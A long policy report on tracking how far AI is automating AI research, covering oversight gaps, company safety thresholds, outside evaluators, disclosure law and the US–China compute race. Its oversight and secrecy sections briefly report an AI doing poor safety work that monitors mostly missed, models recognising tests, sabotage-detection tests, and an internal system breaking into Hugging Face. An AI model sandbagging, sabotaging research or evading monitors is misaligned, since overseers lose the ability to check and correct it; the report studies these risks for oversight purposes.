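Time-tracking software could show how researchers divide their day between writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. A shift from doing research to supervising AI would be strong evidence of automation. A later fall in the time spent supervising would be more worrying, unless the AI had become much more reliable. The software can't record the thinking researchers do away from their computers, though, and it can't easily distinguish careful review from approving output without checking it.

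Chan and colleagues would survey the people involved in a company's major decisions about what AI contributed each time, for example when the company launches a large training run, divides compute between teams or decides to release a model. AI might have analysed some data, or it might have made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. If adopting AI's recommendations in this way became normal, AI would have taken over part of the judgement that it lacked in mid-2026. However, researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

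A company could also list what AI may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. The list takes little work to compile because any company that uses agents has to set these permissions anyway. But requiring approval provides little protection if people approve everything.

Spending is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The share of a company's research budget spent on compute would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if the company planned a bigger training run or had to pay more for chips. A more useful measure compares the compute that runs AI for the company's own researchers with the compute that serves customers. If internal use grew much faster, the company's general growth couldn't explain the difference. Toner and colleagues would also compare how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, which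 would show how far managers trust AI's choices.

The number of research staff is probably the most misleading indicator, because it may hold steady or even grow while the loop is closing. As long as AI can't do some essential step, people who can do it become more valuable, and the company may keep hiring. If AI then took over that step quickly, it could sideline researchers before the company changed its hiring.

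### Oversight

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap if it produces more code and experiments than people can review, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge that helps them notice errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed records of their work and a company can watch them continuously in ways that human staff wouldn't accept.

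A company could measure the gap by taking a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, recording how people reviewed each one, and noting when any defects came to light. If a rising share of serious defects were found only after review, that would be a bad sign. But the measure counts only defects that somebody finds, so the work can appear to improve when checking gets worse.

Deliberate tests avoid some of this problem. In a sealed copy of its systems, a company can tell an AI to sabotage an experiment or hide a flaw in code, then count how often its monitors notice. The test measures whether the company would catch sabotage, but not whether its models would attempt it. Chan and colleagues propose measuring attempts by counting real incidents in which AI tried to subvert research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, so such counts may be far too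 low. Tests of a model's behaviour have a similar weakness, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The combination of indicators matters more than any one of them. If AI's role in major decisions and the defect rate both grew, the company would be relying more on work it was less able to check. Chan and colleagues also recommend measuring separately how much AI helps safety teams and capabilities teams. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so it may be harder to speed up.

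### Effect and feedback

The most direct measure of software progress is the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If that amount used to halve every year and now halves every four months, software is improving three times as fast. But some methods save more compute in larger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms. The measure also doesn't track the best score anyone can reach, which might not be rising.

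Even if software progress is accelerating, AI may not be the cause, and the acceleration may not continue. The growth models also depend on how strongly better AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next model, and how long a full cycle takes.

A company could measure the strength of the feedback by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leaving other teams with the old one, and comparing what they discover with equal compute. It could repeat this with each generation of models, and Burtsev regards the trend across generations as the most informative signal.

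Burtsev calls the fraction of a gain that reaches the next model "operational closure". As a rough measure, a company could count how many promising AI-made improvements end up in its next model. Suppose AI agents find 200 methods that work in small models, and 20 of them are used in the next large one. A year later, the agents find 1,000, but only 30 are used. The number found has risen fivefold and the number used by only 50%, so either testing is a bottleneck or the new ideas are worse. If 100 were used, the same share as before, that would be stronger evidence that the loop is closing. A simple count treats small and large improvements alike, so it would be better to weight each one by the compute it saves.

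Operational closure can be high even when people are involved, because an efficient team of human reviewers can let through most of what AI produces. A fully autonomous system can still achieve little if its ideas fail in large models.

The third quantity is generation time. At a reproduction number of 1.2, shortening the cycle from six months to one month could cut the time a small gain takes to double from almost two years to about four months. Generation time affects how much warning anyone would get. Forethought suggests governments could require frontier developers to report it, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable answers. Release dates would be a poor substitute, since a company can release small updates more often without completing the research loop any faster.

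Burtsev found that existing evidence doesn't separately identify the strength of the feedback, the share that gets through, or the growing difficulty of research. Nobody can calculate a reproduction number for a real company until all three are measured.

### Why no single reading settles the matter

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Toby Ord shows that if this pattern continued, capability after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times its starting level. It would be about 150 times as high after ten months and nearly 500 million times as high after twenty. It would remain finite at every date, although the rising growth rate makes it look as if it is heading towards infinity.

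Whether growth explodes depends on its whole path, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. A measured r above 1 is still limited evidence of an explosion. It is more useful when combined with the trend in r and an estimate of how far the generation time can shrink.

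Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so any speed-up that researchers measure with a single index of capability warrants some caution.

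Time horizons have another problem. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task.

| Chance of getting through an hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 hours |
| 99% | about 69 hours |
| 99.9% | about 690 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

In the last step in the table, the model only goes from very reliable to perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, even though the step looks like an explosion. The model may still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea. Another model might do the same tasks with far less compute, or do much harder ones. A longer horizon also doesn't mean the model works faster, so it won't necessarily shorten the generation time.

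The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small change in an indicator can accompany a large change in the speed of research. Suppose AI does 95% of the research work a thousand times faster than people, who still do the remaining 5% at the old pace. Research is then about 20 times as fast as it was without AI. If AI could do the last 5% equally quickly, the automated share would rise by only five percentage points, but the overall speedup would rise from about 20-fold to 1,000-fold. Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, and it needs compute. Chan and colleagues nevertheless warn that automating a final bottleneck could dramatically accelerate progress while barely changing their metrics, and that many of those metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

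### Can evidence separate the rival views?

Participants in the Georgetown workshop held four broad pictures of how automation might proceed:

- AI takes over more and more of the work, each bottleneck gives way in turn, and progress explodes.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but each advance yields too little to drive the next, and progress levels off.
- Some jobs stay with people, whose pace limits the whole process.
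- Researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

All four predict that AI will write more code and handle longer tasks in the early years. This is why Toner and colleagues concluded that it will be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence. They add that each side can explain away results that seem to count against it. At the time of the workshop, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI takes over a larger share of tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum. Those who expect slow progress can reply that these were the easy tasks, and that finishing them only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

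Several years of records could show somewhat more than this conclusion suggests. The third picture would fit best if the same few jobs stayed with people year after year while everything else sped up, and the fourth would fit best if researchers kept moving to work that had not existed before. The first two are harder to tell apart, since they may look alike until automation is almost complete. It would help if both sides named, a year ahead, the tasks they expected people still to be doing, because a recorded prediction is harder to explain away.

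Toner and colleagues also want evidence on whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. One way to get it is to measure how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. The less it needs, the sooner a breakthrough inside a company could affect the economy or the military.

The workshop participants still thought the evidence was worth collecting. They marked three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measurements of progress in training methods, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

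### Company thresholds

Three leading developers have built thresholds for AI research ability into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detailed definition. Its threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

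Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more compute together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be a much easier condition to meet.

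The consequences of crossing the threshold are less strict than they used to be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models for unwanted tendencies, and pursue unusually ambitious security projects. If its public risk report leaves out information that matters for judging the danger, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

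The recommendations for the industry go further, saying that developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor their own chief executives could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone. It promises to delay development if necessary while it has a clear lead, and it has made further commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are taking similar care. Neither condition would hold in a close race against less careful rivals, although the company says it could still choose to pause.

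In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the previous version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. METR's October estimate, 1.9 times the old rate of progress, is close to the threshold. But the policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. On METR's rough guess about AI's contribution, that rate was itself about 1.2 times the old one, which would make the relevant ratio about 1.6. So the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

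OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped them in 2024. A company could cross this productivity threshold long before its overall progress doubled in speed. The "research intern" that OpenAI says it has built sounds close to this, though people still had to step in during many of its longer tasks.

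OpenAI has shown that it is willing to declare a threshold met in another category, cybersecurity. It announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI made the announcement while releasing Astra to the public, so even reaching that level did not prevent a release.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The threshold depends on what a model could do, so the company's October 2026 finding that its own progress had not sped up doesn't show whether any of its models has crossed that threshold.

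Anthropic looks mainly at effect, OpenAI at productivity and Google DeepMind at potential, so two of these companies could be equally far along and still reach different conclusions about whether the loop is closing.

### Indicators from early to late

The order below is approximate, and the oversight measures matter at every stage.

| Indicator | Kind | Worrying change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
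| Tests of engineering and experiments | Ability | Models match experts on tasks they can't have seen | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Tests of ideas, strategy and messy work | Ability | Models master each new rung faster than the last | Few tests exist, and grading is subjective |
| AI alone compared with people and AI together | Ability | People stop improving the results | Depends on the people and tasks chosen |
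| Researchers' time and AI's permissions | Use | People supervise more, then supervise less | Human approval may be a formality |
| Compute for internal AI work | Use | It grows much faster than compute for customers | More efficient software can hide the growth |
| Defects found after review, and sabotage caught in tests | Oversight | More serious defects, lower detection rate | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds |
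| AI's part in major decisions | Use | People adopt its recommendations almost unchanged | Staff may understate its role |
| Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model | Effect | It holds steady or rises while their number grows | A few large gains may matter more than many small ones |
| Generation time | Effect | It keeps shrinking | Frequent small releases can look like a shorter loop |
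| Compute needed for a fixed score | Effect | It falls faster over several generations of models | Larger models may explain the gain |
| Number of research staff | Use | It falls while progress speeds up | It may not change until automation is almost complete |

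## What could outsiders and rival governments see?

Most of these indicators depend on records that only the developer holds. Nobody outside the developer can tell what share of AI-made improvements reached the next model, or how much compute the developer uses to run AI for its own researchers. Outsiders can test a model's abilities only if they have access to it, and a developer's best research model may be unreleased.

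### Models that stay inside

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what they expected companies to do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because they thought it would make every other risk arrive sooner.

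Field and colleagues give two figures for how many expected secrecy. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the body, they count only the 20 people who clearly answered the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The higher figure probably includes people who expected companies to hold back only some of their models, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

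The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would also speed up competitors' research. Ten interviewees mentioned that compute is scarce, and chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) uses the term "incentive flip" for the point at which using a model internally becomes worth more than selling it.

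AI companies also have a financial reason to release their best models. A startup founder pointed out that these companies have to raise billions of dollars every year, and investors want to see revenue growing. But a company can satisfy its investors by selling a smaller model trained to imitate its best one. Outsiders would then learn little from its public products about what its researchers use.

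The interviews are better evidence of why researchers expect secrecy than of how many do. The sample wasn't random, only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

Even a temporary delay in releasing a model hides capabilities from outsiders, and the same delay hides more as progress speeds up. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If time horizons double every seven months, a six-month delay leaves the best public model with a little over half the time horizon of the best internal one. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, the public model has less than a third.

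Testing a model just before its release is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI system that was still internal broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

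### What companies let outsiders see

Companies publish some of this information, but readers often can't check it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the argument depended substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's original review found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic then prepared changes. A reader without METR's access could have spotted gaps in the argument but couldn't have judged whether the missing evidence filled them.

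Evaluators have gained much more access since then. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

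Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the independent evaluators' conclusions, but it can require them to leave out sensitive information. Some of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report was difficult even to describe, because a description could have revealed it.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the omissions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to supply the full report or the omitted information, which the company considers too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A rival government has little hope of getting the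 evidence by asking when a friendly country's parliament can't see it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

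OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't keep this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed.

These assessments cover whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would work, rather than how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For anyone trying to track recursive self-improvement, this is a bigger limitation than the access rules. METR's study of Anthropic seems to be the only detailed outside measurement of that speedup at any leading developer.

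Its result surprised even people who follow the field closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz found their surprise odd, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Well-informed readers had given that estimate little weight.

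### Legal duties to report

Companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily, but California law also requires some disclosure. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

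The act has three weaknesses as a way of tracking the loop. It defines a catastrophe by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a company could comply fully without revealing that its research had become five times as fast. The public can't read the summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. The act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so software progress, the hardest kind to see, could produce a powerful model that the act doesn't cover.

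The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend more on release, because they apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Lawyers could argue about whether research on a company's next product qualifies for this exclusion.

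A company covered by the EU's AI Act must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training calculations. This could alert the Commission while the model is still in training, but only to the model's size. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety report on each of their most advanced models, normally by the time they release it. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to report how fast its software is improving or how much of its research is done by AI.

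### The view from a rival state

A foreign government has to rely mainly on what it can observe, buy or steal. Satellites can photograph new data centres and their power lines, and the heat from the centres helps analysts estimate how much electricity they use. Trade records and company accounts show roughly how many chips a country or company is buying. A company with few chips can't do a very large training run, so this information helps a government work out the limits of what a rival could be doing.

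Chips look the same from outside whether they are answering customers' questions or running automated researchers. A company could move half of its compute from one job to the other without building anything. Better algorithms are just as hard to see. Suppose analysts have counted a company's chips exactly but can't tell whether its software efficiency is rising threefold or sixfold a year. After two years, their high estimate of what those chips can do would be four times their low one.

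An analysis by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, compares this problem with the detection of the first Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet Union exploded the device in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Over the following weeks, American and British weather aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. Even then, some senior American officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and needed further intelligence to be persuaded. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

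A nuclear explosion is easier to detect than an AI system that starts to improve itself. The explosion happens at a definite moment and scatters particles across borders, and scientists can work out from the particles what produced them. The Modern War Institute doubts that self-improving AI will have any equivalent to the filters that collect those particles. It also expects people to be slow to recognize what is happening, especially if the system doesn't match their idea of intelligence.

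Spying would help, but less than it did with nuclear weapons. Even with Anthropic's private data and cooperation, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed had several plausible interpretations. A spy who copied all of it would face the same uncertainty and have fewer people to ask about it.

A halt in published research can also be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. A similar halt in AI publishing would be a weaker clue, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

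### Missing a breakthrough, or imagining one

A government could fail to notice that a rival's research had sped up dramatically. The Modern War Institute cites two occasions when the United States misjudged a competitor's technology: the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the release of cheap, capable models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Prior beliefs make such mistakes more likely. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications. This is one person's impression, but officials who shared that view could easily dismiss early signs as American marketing.

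A government could also react to a breakthrough that hasn't happened. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs and other intelligence showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. Governments could easily make a similar mistake about AI. A company might announce that AI writes nearly all its code, which is weak evidence of how fast its models are improving. Or it might hold back two generations of models and release them close together, making steady progress look like a sudden jump.

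A government watching a rival's AI programme can usually reduce its risk of missing a breakthrough only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has started a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. It watches for warning signs that would appear in 80% of cases if the loop were real and in 20% if it weren't. When the signs appear, the chance that the loop is real rises to only about 17%, so about five out of six alarms are false. If the government waited for stronger evidence, which would appear in 40% of real cases and 2% of the others, about half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 60% of real breakthroughs. A government that fears being too late will accept more false alarms.

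The company being watched can't easily reassure a frightened rival. It would deny a breakthrough whether or not it had one, so a denial without evidence does little to convince. The evidence most likely to convince a foreign expert is the kind Anthropic removed from METR's report because it could also help competitors catch up.

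## Would a small lead grow into a large one?

How much a government loses by missing a rival's breakthrough depends on how far ahead the breakthrough puts the rival. Leading AI developers are usually only a few months apart. That gap can mean a small or an enormous difference in what their systems can do, depending on how fast AI is improving.

### Months and multiples

Suppose two developers are six months apart and the capability of each grows fourfold a year. Each developer's capability then doubles every six months, so the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

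Now suppose that progress becomes ten times as fast once a developer reaches some threshold, such as the full automation of its research. In the six months before the follower reaches the threshold, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The leader is then 4^5, or 1,024, times as capable as the follower, although it is still only six months ahead.

If the follower then speeds up in the same way, the ratio stays at 1,024. But if it can copy the leader's advances and cut the lag to one month, the ratio falls to about three.

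| Lag | Ratio at the old pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 32 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 8 | about 33,000 |

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up in October 2026 at about twofold, and six months at that pace corresponds to a factor of four.

If capability means software efficiency, a ratio of 1,024 means that the leader can run 1,024 times as many equally able AI workers on the same chips, not that each worker is 1,024 times as clever.

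A lead in capability grows when progress accelerates, even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind, and shrinks when progress slows. Suppose two developers are six months apart and their software at first doubles in capability every six months, as in the earlier example of returns to research. By the leader's eleventh doubling, it is nearly four times as capable as the follower if r is 1.2, but only about 1.4 times as capable if r is 0.8. If software eventually reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it six months after the leader and the gap disappears. A very large lead may therefore be temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do before it ends.

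### What widens a lead

An advantage in compute can widen a developer's lead in time as well as in capability. In the growth equation, the speed of a fully automated loop depends on compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress a quarter as fast from the same starting point. Ten doublings that took the leader 45 months would take the follower about 15 years, unless it could copy some of the leader's advances.

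Secrecy makes copying harder. Today, the people who do the research know its secrets, and they can talk or change jobs. If AI took over the research, fewer people would know anything worth passing on. Thieves could still try to steal the AI, but a leader with much better AI might also have much better computer security.

Keeping the best model for internal use also stops rivals from training their own models on its answers. Because this sacrifices revenue, it suits a company that already has plenty of compute or patient investors.

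### What closes it

A follower can learn a lot from small disclosures by the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer, and Forethought argues that this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Published papers reveal more, and researchers who change employers can bring knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish.

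A more direct method is distillation, in which the follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower needs only ordinary customer access, but it can't copy models that the leader doesn't sell access to.

A follower could catch up overnight by stealing the leader's best model, but it would soon fall behind again. At the fast pace in the example, the stolen model would be only a third as capable as the leader's latest a month later. The follower would also need enough chips to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A company that short of compute might steal an automated researcher and still run far fewer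 copies of it than the company that built it.

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that other organisations could run and modify the model on their own machines. Open-weight releases give every follower the same starting point. They can also speed up the whole field, as Burtsev found in the model of linked laboratories.

Diminishing returns help the follower as long as people do the research. If β is 0.5, a follower whose software is half as efficient as the leader's improves about 1.4 times as fast with the same number of researchers. Under full automation, the leader's better software also gives it more AI researchers. If r is above 1, this advantage outweighs the diminishing returns, and a follower with equal compute can't catch up without copying the leader.

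### The gap between models in late 2026

Open-weight models are convenient for measuring how far followers lag, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a public closed model had first matched that score.

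On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its launch, so at least by this measure, followers have not fallen much further behind.

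The measured lag depends on the test. In May, Epoch AI used its own capabilities index to put the average lag for 2026 at four months. In the same month, *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not. If so, the secret tests are the better guide, and the true gap is nearer the high end.

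None of these figures covers unreleased models, as Raschka points out.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. On its figures, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, the same lag means closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. If horizons doubled ten times as fast as on Mozilla's figures, closed models could handle tasks 256 times as long.

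### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites. It uses satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside. The working part of the site has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

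One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but the figures for chip production look similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei is on course to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit what it most needs to expand.

Buildings and electricity are a smaller problem for China than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts for the United States at the end of 2026. China therefore has over two fifths as much power for computers as the United States, but its chips are much weaker.

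Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity Cottier and Bye found at Horinger.

### The rule on remote access

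The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence if a data centre that already has the chips later takes on such customers.

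The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between linked data centres. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

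The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Officials will decide case by case on applications for Chinese use, so the effect will depend on how many they approve.

American companies have meanwhile been making distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the new rule and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown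 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

These are early reports, and Chinese companies may find other sources of chips or get more out of the ones they have. If the lag grew from three months to nine, the leader's advantage in the earlier example would rise from 1.4 times to 2.8 times at the old pace. At ten times that pace, it would rise from 32 times to about 33,000. The controls therefore matter much more if an intelligence explosion happens.

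A software-only explosion would run on chips that companies had already installed, so restrictions imposed after it began would have little effect on it.

### Software or factories

A software-only intelligence explosion would favour whoever had the most compute and the best algorithms when it started. In late 2026 that means a few American companies. China could not build enough chip factories to catch up in the year or two the explosion might last, so its best hope would be to copy the software.

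An explosion that needed new factories, power stations and robots would suit China better. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's enormous expansion of its electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. Forethought thinks China could come to produce more than half of the world's output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. Construction also takes years, which gives every follower more time to copy the leader.

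In the case in between, where progress depends on better chips from existing factories, countries that lead in neither AI nor heavy industry would have a lot of influence. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. The United States depends on both, though it can count on their cooperation more than China can.

These types of explosion could also follow one another. The United States might win the software phase but then need a decade of construction to make full use of its AI. Followers could spend that decade catching up in software.

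### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a lasting lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and presents the administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance". Forethought asks whether a lead in AI could eventually grow until one country produced nearly everything. That country could then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

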